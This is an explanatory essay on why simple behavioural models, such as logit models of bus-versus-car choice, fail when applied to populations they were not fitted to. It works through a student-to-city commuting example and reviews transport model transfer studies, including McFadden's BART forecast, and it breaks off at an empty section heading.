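# Why simple models of human behaviour fail on people they were not fitted to, and how to choose which variables to model

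## What is a simplified model of behaviour, and why simplify at all?

A behavioural model is a rule that predicts what people do from a chosen list of facts about them and their situation. Transport planners use such models to forecast how many passengers a new bus line will carry, economists to forecast what shoppers will buy, and banks to guess which borrowers will repay. These models leave out most facts about a person. The omissions are often harmless, but they tend to cause errors when someone applies a model built on one group of people to another group for whom the missing facts matter more.

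A person who travels to a university campus each morning can go by bus or by car. A planner who wants to predict the choice might write down the travel time by bus and by car, the bus fare, the price of parking and the person's income. Each of these is a *variable*, a feature of the person or the situation that the model uses. The planner must then work out how strongly each variable affects the choice, such as how much ten extra minutes on the bus put people off. The number that represents the strength of this effect is a *parameter*. The planner collects records of real trips and picks the value that brings the model's predictions as close to the records as possible, which modellers call *fitting*.

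The *training population* is the people whose trips the planner used to fit the model, and the *target population* is the people whose trips the planner then predicts. The target population may be the same people a month later, or largely different people, as when a city applies a model of student commuters to all its residents. An *omitted variable* is anything that affects the choice but is not on the planner's list, such as a bad knee, a child to drop at nursery, or a dislike of crowds.

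### From values to probabilities

The standard model for choices like this one is the *logit model*. The planner first gives each option a value, written V, by multiplying each variable by its parameter and adding up the results. For two options, the probability of taking the bus is then

P(bus) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_bus − V_car)))

where exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Only the difference between the two values enters the formula. If bus and car are equally good, the difference is zero, exp(0) is 1, and the probability is one half. As the bus gets better relative to the car the probability climbs towards 1, and as it gets worse the probability sinks towards 0, without ever quite reaching either.

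*The Multinomial Logit Model*, a chapter in TFResource's online guide for travel forecasters, gives the example of a commuter whose household earns $50,000 a year and whose trip takes 30 minutes by car or 50 by public transport. Each minute lowers an option's value by 0.02. Driving gets a fixed bonus of 1.1, plus 0.008 for every thousand dollars of income. So driving is worth 1.1 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.9 and transit is worth −1.0. If we leave out the example's third option, a shared ride, the difference of −1.9 gives this commuter a 13% chance of taking transit.

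Cutting the transit journey by 20 minutes adds 0.4 to its value and raises the probability of choosing it from 13% to 18%. The same improvement would move an evenly split commuter from 50% to 60%, and one who almost never takes the bus from about 2% to about 3%. A plot of the probability against the difference in value is S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat at the ends.

The fixed bonus of 1.1 is not attached to any variable. It stands for whatever makes people prefer driving once time and income are accounted for, such as comfort, privacy, or being able to shop on the way home. It amounts to the average effect of these omitted variables across the training population.

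The formula gives a probability rather than a plain answer because the researcher doesn't know all of the commuter's reasons. Kenneth Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) splits the value of each option into a part that the researcher knows, apart from some parameters, and a remainder that the researcher treats as random. The bad knee and the nursery run belong to the remainder, although they aren't random to the commuter. TFResource explains that to get the logit formula from this split, the modeller has to assume that the remainders follow a particular bell-like distribution, and that they are independent and identically distributed across options and individuals. This is a strong assumption, because it means that the unlisted reasons vary in the same way for everybody.

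When assumptions of this kind are false, the model may be *misspecified*. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt defines a model as misspecified if no setting of its parameters makes it match the true distribution of outcomes. His example is a straight line fitted to points that lie on a curve. The bus model would have a similar problem if travellers minded the first half hour a great deal and hardly noticed the minutes after that. A model that gives every minute the same weight cannot be right for them, whatever the weight. Fitted to short trips, it will make time look very important, and fitted to long trips it will make time look trivial. More records of the same trips would only make the wrong estimate more precise. According to the statistics notes *Misspecification in Statistical Models*, we should very rarely believe a model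 is well-specified, so the practical question is usually how much the error matters, and for whom.

### Why nobody models everything

A planner who worries about the bad knee can add a variable for health, then one for children, then one for the weather, and needs some reason to stop adding more.

One reason is that modellers can't get many of the inputs. The best evidence comes from a study of school grades. Hundreds of researchers competed to predict the grades of American 15-year-olds from 12,942 survey answers, collected between each child's birth and ninth birthday. The best entry scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 is perfect. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the algorithms had missed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024).

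Some of what the predictions missed happened after the survey had ended. Charles attended an online school from the dining room, where his parents could watch him, until the term in question, when he moved to the basement and played video games. His average was 1.75, against a prediction of 3.15. The survey could have covered other things but did not, such as the elderly neighbour who got Lola ready for school each morning while her mother was in trouble. It also covered some things too coarsely. Hennessey's mother sometimes threw her out of the house, but the lowest answer the survey offered for their relationship was "not very close", which grouped her with children whose mothers were merely distant. The interviews did not produce a short list of extra questions that would have fixed the predictions, and this seems to me the more discouraging finding.

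Grades are not unusually hard to predict. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* used several flexible algorithms to predict how long individual people live from core sociodemographic variables. The best algorithm scored 0.013 on the same scale, and most of its predictions fell between the ages of 76 and 82.

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling such outcomes unpredictable. They argue that an outcome is hard to predict only relative to the information collected, and that better measurement may one day make life trajectories easy to predict. The principle is hard to fault, but it is of little help to a planner who has to work with this year's survey and a limited budget.

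Even if the planner could measure anything, she would still have to estimate all the parameters. For example, five students might live 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 metres from a bus stop and make 8, 6, 7, 4 and 5 of their ten weekly journeys by bus. The best straight line through these points has two parameters, a height and a slope. It is slightly wrong for every student, by at most 1.2 journeys, and it predicts 3.6 bus journeys for a new student who lives 600 metres away. A curve with five parameters can pass through all five points exactly, but it predicts 33 bus journeys for the new student, who makes only ten journeys a week.

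This is *overfitting*. When a model has too many parameters for the data, fitting captures accidents of the particular records along with the pattern. More data of the same kind will reduce overfitting but will not correct misspecification, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship.

A model of real survey data can quickly end up with far more parameters than people to fit them to. In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, the working paper behind the grades study, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) imagined an expert who cuts the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allows them to interact only in pairs. The model would still have 1,000 parameters for the single variables and 499,500 for the pairs. The researchers in the competition had data on 2,121 children to learn from, or one child for every 236 parameters.

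The same authors split the expected squared error of any prediction into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among people who look identical on the chosen variables. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction for such a group and the group's true average. Adding a variable can reduce irreducible error by separating people who previously looked identical, but it also splits the data into smaller groups, which can increase learning error. Whether the total error rises or falls depends on how many people the modeller has observed.

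A faithful model can be too large to use. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the ecologist Richard Levins (1966) estimated that a faithful, one-to-one model of interacting species would need perhaps 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Computers of the day could not solve the equations, and he thought that even a solution would be so complicated that it "would have no meaning for us". Faster computers have since made such equations easier to solve, but they have helped much less with measuring the parameters or understanding the answer.

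### Levins's trade-off

More generally, Levins argued that no model can maximise generality (applying to many cases), realism (reflecting the processes actually at work) and precision (giving exact predictions) at once. He saw his colleagues giving up one to get the other two. Fishery biologists gave up generality and got accurate predictions for particular situations. Physicists who had moved into biology gave up realism, writing general equations that ignored such things as time lags. Levins himself preferred to give up precision and predict only the direction in which a quantity would change. In the commuting case, a detailed model of one campus resembles the fishery work, while "longer bus journeys mean fewer passengers" is the kind of claim Levins preferred. It is probably true in most cities, but it doesn't help a planner decide how many buses to buy.

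The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist Steven Orzack argued in 1993 that a model can become more realistic without becoming less general or less precise. Plutynski (2006), in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, sets out their case. On their definitions, a model is more general if it applies to more real systems, more realistic if it includes more variables known to have an effect, and precise if it yields point predictions. If a modeller adds a term for crowding to a model of population growth, the old model is the special case of the new one where that term is zero. The new model is therefore more realistic and no less general or precise. A planner could do the same by adding a parking charge to a model and setting it to zero wherever parking is free.

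Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that he had never denied that all three could rise together, since a poor model can improve in every respect. His claim was that in good models, near the limit of what is possible, a gain in one respect means a loss in another. If extra terms always helped, he asked, "why would anyone ever stop adding terms?" He also denied that an extra variable always adds realism. A model of plant growth that includes zinc and magnesium but omits nitrogen is more detailed than one that refers only to nutrients in general, but it is less realistic.

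Orzack and Sober seem to be right that a model with all three virtues is logically possible. But Hasnes-Beninson (2024), in *A strategy to what end?*, reads the original argument as the practical claim that a model maximising all three would be unmanageable, and their objection does not refute that claim. Adding the parking term, for example, means estimating another parameter from the same limited set of trips used to estimate all the others.

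### What the model is for

Levins added that whether a simplification is legitimate depends on the question. The founders of population genetics assumed a constant environment, although they knew that environments vary. They wanted to find out whether weak natural selection could produce evolutionary change at all, and including the variation would have complicated that question needlessly. Later biologists could not make the same assumption when they asked how species respond to changing environments, because the variation was what they were studying.

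Models of people serve various purposes. A bus company wants a forecast of passenger numbers. The designer of a program that plans journeys for travellers wants it to choose as a sensible traveller would, without copying mistakes such as oversleeping. An economist who asks what commuters want needs something in the model that corresponds to the ordinary idea of wanting. A psychologist may care only about commuters' mental processes and accept a model that gives no usable forecast.

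A simplification can go unnoticed in one of these jobs and cause serious errors in another. Suppose a logit model gives each of a thousand commuters a 13% chance of taking the bus on any trip. Its forecast of about 130 passengers may be excellent. But if a programmer uses the same model to simulate one commuter's week, with a fresh draw for every trip, the simulated commuter will soon drive to campus in the morning, take the bus home, and the next day drive to campus again in a car that is still parked there. This happens because the model does not track where the car is, an omission that hardly affects the passenger count.

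Inferring what people want is harder to get right, because nobody can check the answer against a record of trips. Steinhardt gives the example of shoppers who prefer cold drinks on warm days, in a dataset that does not include the temperature. A model fitted to this data may attribute their choices to some other variable that changes with the weather, or it may assign the drinks values that are too close together, as if the shoppers hardly cared which they got. Either way, the model could still predict sales well in similar conditions, even though the quantity it labels "utility" did not match the shoppers' actual preferences. The error becomes apparent when someone relies on the inferred preferences in new circumstances. Steinhardt's more serious example is the design of timber auctions, where a seller must know what the bidders value in order to predict how they will bid under different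 rules.

A model can forecast well without answering the psychologist's question of how people decide. Some commuters weigh up time and cost every morning; others did so once, years ago, and have taken the same bus ever since. While the timetable stays the same, one logit model may fit both kinds equally well, and we would need to see how they respond to a timetable change to tell them apart.

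## What goes wrong when a model of student commuters is applied to a whole city?

Suppose a planner surveys the students at one campus, fits a logit model to their journeys, and uses it to forecast how many people in the surrounding city will take the bus. The numbers in this example are invented, and every commuter faces the same journey, so that readers can check each step by hand. But the gap between students and other commuters is realistic. In *How time-use and transportation barriers limit on-campus participation of university students*, Allen and Farber report that 64% of the Toronto-area students in their sample travelled by public transport and 12% drove. Among people commuting to work in the same region, 24% took public transport and 68% drove.

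### The forecast for students

The bus takes 40 minutes and costs $2. Driving takes 20 minutes and costs $8, most of it for parking. For students, each minute lowers an option's value by 0.04 and each dollar lowers it by 0.40:

V_bus = −0.04 × 40 − 0.40 × 2 = −1.6 − 0.8 = −2.4

V_car = −0.04 × 20 − 0.40 × 8 = −0.8 − 3.2 = −4.0

The bus is ahead by 1.6, so the probability of taking it is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.6)) = 1 / 1.202, or 83%.

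Suppose this model is exactly right for students, so that 83% of them do take the bus and they respond to fare changes just as it predicts. A small survey or a bad fit then can't explain the model's errors when it is applied to the whole city.

### The truth about the city

People in the city differ from students in two ways. They mind each dollar half as much, so their cost parameter is −0.20. Half of them, but none of the students, also have to drop off a child on the way to work, which lowers the value of the bus for them by 2.5.

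For city commuters without a child, the bus is worth −1.6 − 0.4 = −2.0 and the car −0.8 − 1.6 = −2.4. The bus is ahead by 0.4, and 60% of them take it. For those with a child, the difference is 0.4 − 2.5 = −2.1, and only 11% take the bus. The share for the whole city is halfway between the two:

(59.9% + 10.9%) / 2 = 35.4%

The student model predicts 83%, which is 47.8 percentage points too high. How much of this error is due to the cost parameter and how much to leaving out children depends on which one the planner corrects first. Correcting the cost parameter first lowers the forecast by 23.3 points, and adding children to the model then lowers it by 24.5. In the opposite order, adding children lowers it by 27.1 points and correcting the cost parameter lowers it by 20.7.

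A planner who knew all of this could still get the wrong share by averaging people's penalties before applying the logit formula. If half the commuters have a penalty of 2.5, the average penalty is 1.25, and the average difference in value is 0.4 − 1.25 = −0.85. The formula then gives 30% instead of the correct 35%, because its curve is not a straight line. The British Department for Transport's *Bespoke Mode Choice Models* (2014) warns forecasters against this shortcut and tells them to calculate each person's probability before averaging.

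### A cut in the fare

Planners usually want to know what will happen if they change something. Suppose the bus company cuts the fare by $1.

In the student model, this adds 0.40 to the value of the bus. The bus's lead over the car grows from 1.6 to 2.0, and its predicted share rises by 4.9 percentage points, from 83.2% to 88.1%.

In the real city, the cut adds only 0.20 to the difference. Among people without a child, the difference rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and the share rises from 59.9% to 64.6%, a gain of 4.7 percentage points. Among people with a child, the difference rises from −2.1 to −1.9 and the share rises from 10.9% to 13.0%, a gain of 2.1 points. The average gain is 3.4 points.

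The model's estimate of the share of people who take the bus is off by 48 percentage points, but its estimate of how much that share will rise after the cut is off by only 1.5 points.

### How matching the observed share makes the forecast worse

The planner now counts passengers and finds that 35% of the city takes the bus. The planner can correct the model by adding a constant to the value of the bus, chosen so that the model reproduces the count. Planners commonly do this. The Department for Transport recommends it when the influence of variables left out of the model may have changed since the model was fitted, and San Diego's planning agency, SANDAG, adds constants when its logit models don't reproduce observed shares.

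A share of 35.4% corresponds to a difference in value of ln(0.354 / 0.646) = −0.60, where ln is the natural logarithm. The student model gives a difference of +1.6, so the constant must be −2.20. With this constant, the fare cut raises the difference from −0.60 to −0.20 and the predicted share from 35.4% to 45.0%. The predicted gain is now 9.6 points, almost three times the true gain.

| | Share before the cut | Share after the cut | Gain in points |
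|---|---|---|---|
| The real city | 35.4% | 38.8% | 3.4 |
| Student model | 83.2% | 88.1% | 4.9 |
| Student model with a constant of −2.20 | 35.4% | 45.0% | 9.6 |

The reason lies in the S-shape of the logit curve. Its steepness at any point is p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of taking the bus, so for a small cut in the fare,

gain ≈ size of the cut × strength of the cost parameter × p(1 − p)

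For the original student model this gives 0.40 × 0.140, or 5.6 points. For the real city it gives 0.20 × 0.169, or 3.4 points, where 0.169 is the average steepness of the two groups. For the model with the constant it gives 0.40 × 0.229, or 9.1 points. (The exact gains differ a little because the steepness changes along the way.)

The original model therefore contained two errors that partly cancelled. Its cost parameter was twice as strong as it should have been, but the model also put everybody near the flat top of the curve, where a change in fare has little effect. The constant moved everybody down to a steep part of the curve but did not change the cost parameter.

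Even with the correct cost parameter, the planner would not get the right answer this way. The constant needed to match the count would then be −1.00, and the predicted gain would be 4.7 points instead of 3.4. A constant gives every commuter the same mild reluctance to take the bus, whereas in the real city half the commuters have a strong reason to avoid it and the other half have none. Nobody in the city has a 35% chance of taking the bus. There is an exact rule for the difference this makes:

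average of p(1 − p) = p̄(1 − p̄) − variance of p

where p̄ is the overall share. Here that is 0.229 − 0.060 = 0.169. The more the commuters differ from each other in ways the model leaves out, the more a model that matches only their average will exaggerate their response to a small change.

The unadjusted student model came closer on the $1 cut by luck. If the company instead raised the fare by $3, the true loss would be 9.7 points. The unadjusted model predicts a loss of 23.3 points and the adjusted model predicts 21.2. The adjusted model is slightly closer, but both predict more than twice the true loss, which is too inaccurate to be useful.

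A planner can match a single observed share with any cost parameter by choosing a suitable constant. Even a model with only a constant of −0.60 reproduces the 35%, but it predicts that fares have no effect. The forecasting guide *Model calibration and validation* warns of models like this, which closely reproduce present conditions but are too insensitive to be useful for analysing changes. Planners at WFRC, a regional council in Utah, stopped short of a full match for a similar reason. More calibration would have improved the fit for rapid buses in the base year but made the model overpredict their use later.

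*The Use of Alternative Specific Constants in Choice Modeling* (Tardiff, 1978) shows that leaving constants out of a model can distort its other parameters. In one made-up example, 10% of men and 10% of women take the bus. A model with no constant predicts 50% for men, so it can only match the 10% for women with a large negative parameter for being female, −2.2. This makes it look as if sex affects bus use when it does not. The commuting example goes wrong because only the constant is changed, while the cost parameter is still the one fitted to other people.

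### A different mix of people or situations

The student model can fail in the city for three reasons. City residents may face different journeys, they may weigh the same factors differently, or a factor missing from the model may be more common among them than among students.

The model can still predict correctly when journeys differ. Suppose the city's commuters were just like the students but lived further out, so that the trip took 60 minutes by bus or 30 by car, at the same prices. The bus would be ahead by 1.2, and the student model would correctly predict that 77% would take it. The planner would be wrong only if she reused the 83% instead of rerunning the model with the new times.

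*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves a theorem about cases where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes does not. If the model is correctly specified, meaning it can represent that relation, then for a large class of such problems, maximum likelihood estimation on the training population alone does as well in the target population as any method could.

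A straight-line model fitted to short rides can be wrong about long ones. Take again the travellers who mind the first half hour on a bus most, and suppose that each of those 30 minutes lowers the value of taking the bus by 0.06 and each later minute lowers it by only 0.01. If all the students ride for less than half an hour, a straight-line model will fit them perfectly with a parameter of −0.06. For an hour's ride in the city, the model gives −3.6, but the correct value is −1.8 − 0.3 = −2.1. Because of this error of 1.5, the model would predict an 18% chance of taking the bus for a commuter whose actual chance is 50%.

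When a model is misspecified, the version that best fits the training population can be drastically different from the version that best fits a new mix of people. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) makes this point and traces it to work by Shimodaira in 2000.

### Different parameters

In the example, a dollar matters half as much to city commuters as to students. Dividing the time parameter by the cost parameter gives the amount a commuter would pay to save a minute. Students would pay 0.04 / 0.40 = $0.10, or $6 an hour, while city commuters would pay 0.04 / 0.20 = $0.20, or $12 an hour. Using the students' figure for the city would cause errors that measuring the city's journey times and fares more carefully could not correct.

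Parameters can also differ between two groups who want the same things. The Department for Transport notes that the size of a logit model's parameters depends on how much the reasons the model doesn't list vary. If these reasons vary more in the city than among students, all the city's parameters will be closer to zero, and people will seem to respond less to every variable. This doesn't change the ratios between parameters, so the value of an hour would still be $6. Here the ratio has doubled, which suggests a real difference in how the two groups weigh money against time.

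Adding variables to the model may remove a difference in parameters. If a dollar matters less to city residents because they earn more than students, a model in which the weight of a dollar depends on income could describe both groups with the same parameters. Whether the planner calls the problem different parameters or an omitted variable therefore depends on which variables she started with.

### An omitted variable

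The children are a clearer case. Let y stand for taking the bus, x for the variables in the model (here times and fares), and z for whether the person has a child to drop off. Everyone with a given x either has a child to drop off or does not. The share who take the bus is therefore the bus riders with a child plus the bus riders without one, and each of these is the size of the group multiplied by the share of the group who ride:

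P(y|x) = Σ_z P(y|x,z) P(z|x)

The vertical bar means "given", and Σ_z means "sum over the possible values of z". Of 1,000 city commuters, 500 × 0.599 + 500 × 0.109 = 354 take the bus.

A model without z can learn only the left-hand side. Now suppose that P(y|x,z) is the same everywhere, so that two people with the same journeys and the same childcare duties are equally likely to take the bus, whether or not they are students. This rules out different parameters. P(z|x) may still differ, and subtracting the students' equation from the city's gives

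P_city(y|x) − P_student(y|x) = Σ_z P(y|x,z) [P_city(z|x) − P_student(z|x)]

*Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) derives the square of this expression as the error of a model that is moved from one hospital to another, when the two hospitals treat the same hidden subgroups of patients in different proportions. More data from the first hospital would not remove the error.

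When z can only be yes or no, the right-hand side becomes a product:

[P(y|x, child) − P(y|x, no child)] × [P_city(child|x) − P_student(child|x)]

With the city's cost parameter, this is (0.109 − 0.599) × (0.5 − 0) = −0.245. That is the 24.5-point drop in the forecast from accounting for children after the cost parameter was corrected.

If either bracket is zero, leaving out the variable causes no error in the forecast share. The omission matters only if the variable affects behaviour among people with the same values for the model's variables, and is more common among such people in one population than in the other. A model can therefore leave out nearly everything about its commuters and still work well for the group it was fitted to. A dislike of crowds might have a large effect on bus use, but omitting it would cause no error provided it is as common in the city as on campus.

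The three causes are hard to tell apart in real data because an omitted variable can look like either of the other two. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a hidden variable affects both x and y, a change in how common it is can alter the mix of x, the overall share of y and the relation between x and y together. In the paper's simulation, y rises with x within every environment, but a line fitted using only x slopes downwards.

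The same thing could happen with buses. Suppose that half of the city commuters with a 40-minute bus ride have a child to drop off, but only a fifth of those with a 30-minute ride do, because families live further out. The drive and the prices are the same for everyone. The true bus shares are 35% for the 40-minute ride and 58% for the 30-minute ride. A logit model that leaves out children attributes the whole gap to the extra ten minutes, so its estimate of the effect is 0.094 per minute, more than twice the true 0.04. The planner would conclude that city people dislike long bus rides much more than students do, and might spend money on faster buses when the real obstacle is having to drop off a child.

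### A variable that never varies

Could the planner have found out from her student survey that children matter? Not if no student has one. For students P(no child|x) is 1, and the sum shrinks to a single term:

P_student(y|x) = P(y|x, no child)

This equation leaves out the effect of having children. Adding a variable for children would not help, because its value would be zero for every student. A parameter of −2.5, 0 or +2.5 would therefore fit the data equally well. If every student had a child, the effect would be the same for all of them and would become part of the model's constant.

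No test of fit on student data can therefore reveal the problem. The planner could survey a million more students, or hold back half of the records and check the predictions against them, and the model would still pass. The correction that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues propose for hidden subgroups also fails here. It multiplies each group's contribution by the group's share in the target population divided by its share in the training population. Parents make up half of the target population and none of the training population, so their multiplier would be 0.5 divided by zero. For this reason, the method requires every group in the target population to appear in the training population.

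Epidemiologists know this problem well. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, argued that comparing the sick with the healthy will not detect a necessary cause of a disease if everyone in the population has the same exposure to it. It finds only what makes some people more susceptible than others. Marmot, in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, gives the example of a population in which everybody has smoked the same amount, where a study would not identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer.

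Even when a cause varies, how much it explains of the differences between individuals can be a poor guide to its importance. Marmot reports that age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the individual variation in lung cancer deaths among British civil servants, since most smokers do not die of the disease. Yet 95% of those deaths were among smokers.

An experiment on students would not solve this problem either. If the planner gave randomly chosen students a $1 discount, she would learn how it affects students, but none of them would have a child. In the city, the discount has less than half as much effect on people with a child (2.1 points) as on people without (4.7). Medical trials have a similar weakness. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) gives the example of a heart drug whose effect may depend on patients' genes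 or on how reliably they take it, and either of these may be distributed differently in the trial than in the national population. If researchers never recorded the variable, they cannot use the trial to estimate how strongly it changes the effect. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (2020) explains this problem for severity of addiction in a trial of substance abuse treatment.

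A little variation in a variable may not be enough to estimate its effect. If the survey includes one student with a child, and she drives, the planner has learned almost nothing, because 17% of the students without children also drive. The parameter for children would not be statistically significant. The Department for Transport advises that, strictly, only significant parameters should stay in a model used for forecasting, but that it is also wrong to reject a key policy variable because it narrowly misses significance. The forecaster therefore has to use some judgement, and must base it on something other than the student survey.

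Data on a wider population can show how being a student affects travel choices, which data on students alone cannot. *Modeling travel demand for dorm and non-dorm university students* (Hajouj, Knapen and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse of what the planner does. It uses a household travel survey of Flanders, which includes employed people and pensioners, to predict how students at Hasselt University travel. Because the survey covered both students and workers, the researchers could estimate that being a student, rather than employed, lowers the value of driving by 1.51 and raises that of public transport by 0.465. Together, these differences would raise a person's chance of choosing public transport over driving from 50% to 88%.

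When the model was applied to the university, the parameters for employed people and pensioners dropped out, since everyone there was a student. A survey of students alone could not have produced those two estimates. A model fitted to such a survey would have included the effect of being a student in its constants, and anyone who then used it for the whole of Flanders would have treated office workers as students.

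## How well have real travel models carried over to other people, places and years?

Transport researchers have tested fitted travel models on new people, cities and years since the 1970s. The best-known success is a forecast for BART, the railway that opened around San Francisco Bay that decade.

### The BART forecast

Before BART, planners mostly relied on gravity models, which predict the number of trips between two districts from the districts' sizes and the travel time between them. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, Daniel McFadden (2002) recalls that it was very hard to get useful answers from these models about a railway that did not exist yet. He proposed modelling individual commuters' choices instead, and picked BART as the test. His team surveyed Bay Area residents in 1972 and 1973, and interviewed them again in 1975, when the trains were running.

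McFadden described the model in a chapter of *Emerging Transportation Planning Methods* (1978). It was a logit model with 22 parameters, fitted to 771 commuters who could drive alone, share a car, walk to a bus or drive to a bus. It described each journey by its cost relative to the commuter's wage, the time spent riding, walking and waiting, the number of transfers, and the time between buses. It described each commuter by variables including family income, the number of cars and drivers in the household, and how close to the centre the commuter lived. To add the railway, the team assumed that a train was like a bus in every respect the model did not measure. For instance, they used the same constant for driving to a BART station as for driving to a bus stop.

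McFadden's team forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, and in 1975 it carried 6.2%. The official forecast had been about 15%. McFadden says his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport.

That error was larger than his remark suggests. Kenneth Train, who worked on the project, reported the full results in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (1977). The model predicted that 7.5% of commuters would walk to a BART station and take the train, but only four people in the sample, or 0.6%, did so. Train then removed those four people and the option of walking to BART, and recalculated everything. McFadden's table shows the recalculated figures.

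| | Forecast, all options | Actual | Forecast without walking to BART | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

With every option included, the model's forecast for BART was nearly twice the true share. This was still more accurate than the official forecast, but less accurate than the near-perfect match that made the project famous.

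Even the match in the right-hand columns was partly luck. The 6.2% is 39 riders in a sample of 631, and another sample of that size could easily have had six more or six fewer, which would change the share by about one percentage point. The forecast was also imprecise. For people who drove to BART it was 5.3%, with a standard error of 2.4 points, so any true share from about 0.5% to 10% would have been consistent with it. McFadden acknowledges in his chapter that the forecast was closer than anyone could have expected with errors this large.

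The model was also much better at predicting totals than at predicting who would ride. In the 1975 sample, 33 people drove to BART, and the model predicted 35. But the probabilities it gave those 33 people added up to only about 9. The rest of the predicted 35 came from small probabilities given to commuters who travelled some other way.

### Why the model put too many people on trains

Train looked first at a known weakness of logit models. When a new option appears, a logit model predicts that it will draw travellers from all the existing options in proportion to their shares. In an example from McFadden's chapter, shoppers split evenly between the city centre and a shopping mall. If a second, identical mall opens, the model predicts that each of the three places will get a third of the shoppers, but the two malls would probably share the half who already preferred malls. Similarly, a logit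 model might predict that too many BART riders will come from cars and too few from buses. Train therefore fitted two models without this property. They overpredicted public transport use by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the logit model, so this weakness could explain only part of the error.

A second problem was in the data. The team had calculated walking times for 1975 from a map of the bus network planned for 1980. They removed the bus lines that did not exist yet but kept the short walks those lines would have made possible, which made buses look more convenient than they were.

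The overprediction of walking to BART seems to have had a different cause. When Train refitted the model to data from after BART opened, the constant for walking to BART was well below the one for walking to a bus, which the team had used in its place. Something not among the model's variables put people off walking to BART. Train checked whether they minded each minute of the walk more, perhaps because many stations stood among car parks, but found no significant difference.

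The commuters in the first sample did not have the option of walking to a BART train, so their choices could not have shown how people would feel about doing so, however many commuters the team had surveyed. The same problem, a variable that never varies, stopped the planner in the last section from learning about children.

### Equal parameters and good predictions

Researchers who compared Bay Area commuters before and after BART opened reached opposite conclusions. McCarthy (1982) found that the parameters of a pre-BART model could be transferred over time. Once the model was updated to account for BART, its predictions and the responses it implied to changes in price and travel time were generally accurate. Talvitie and Kirshner (1978), in *Specification, Transferability and the Effect of Data Outliers*, used two Bay Area surveys, one from before the opening and one from after, and surveys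 from Washington and Minneapolis-St. Paul. They concluded that parameters did not appear to transfer within a region, between regions or over time, although they called their findings "occasionally contradictory".

Part of the difficulty is that a model can pass one kind of test and fail another. McFadden's 1973 model predicted BART's share well once walkers were excluded, but it failed a formal test of whether it could account for the 1975 choices.

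Other researchers have found the same thing with models of how many trips people make. The National Academies' *Travel Demand Forecasting* (2012), which reviews decades of transfer studies, describes one in which Koppelman and Rose moved such models between two sectors of each of three American urban areas. The parameters differed greatly and statistical tests rejected the transfer, yet the transferred models predicted reasonably well. A later study of Tel Aviv and Haifa also rejected equal parameters but found that the models predicted the totals well.

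With enough data, a statistical test can reject a transferred model over differences too small to matter in practice. A model can also predict the total well and still be wrong about the effect of a change. In the invented city of the last section, a model with the wrong cost parameter reproduced the bus share exactly but exaggerated the effect of a fare cut almost threefold. For a planner who wants to change something, it is more useful to check, as McCarthy did, whether the transferred model responds to prices and times as a newly fitted one does.

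### From one city to another

According to a National Academies review of models of travel to airports, a 1976 study by Atherton and Ben-Akiva suggested that models of commuting might transfer fairly well. McFadden and colleagues looked more closely in 1977. Their evidence was mixed on transfer between groups of travellers within one region, and not very encouraging on transfer between regions.

Cities are harder to compare when researchers have surveyed them in different ways, as they usually have. McCoomb avoided this problem in 1986 by fitting the same model to each of the ten largest Canadian cities, using data from the same survey on the same day. The parameters still differed, but some were close enough for McCoomb to conclude that planners could move a model between cities of similar size, layout and transport system. This gives little support to moving a model from a campus to a metropolis.

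Rossi and Outwater showed in 1999 how much the choice of source city can matter. They took the parameters of models from 11 American metropolitan areas and adjusted each model's constant so that all the models gave the same assumed public transport share for one journey in another region. They then applied the models to a second, imaginary journey there, and the predicted public transport shares ranged from 10.2% to 19.8%. A planner using one model would buy almost twice as many buses as a planner using another, and neither could have seen the problem from the first journey. The airport review similarly warns that in its own field, adjusting the constants usually improves a borrowed model's predictions but may create "a false sense of confidence".

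Differences in income are a likely reason when a model fails to transfer. According to the airport review, models without an income variable would most likely not work well at all in a place with a very different distribution of incomes. Wilmot's 1995 study of South African cities, as summarised by the National Academies, supports this for models of how many trips households make. These models transferred less well where average incomes differed more, and they improved substantially when Wilmot updated the constant with local data.

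Researchers still test whether models transfer because collecting local data is expensive. Kavta, Bösehans and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the spatial transferability of mode choice models*, took models of how people in Amsterdam would use hubs for shared electric vehicles and applied them to Manchester. The service is too new to have years of records, so the project behind the study asked people to choose between hypothetical journeys, each with a stated time, cost and time needed to reach the nearest shared vehicle. It recruited respondents through professional survey panels and accepted only adults with a driving licence. An advantage of this method is that both cities get the same questions. But it only tests transfer between panel members, who may differ from other people in their city.

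### Who answers the survey

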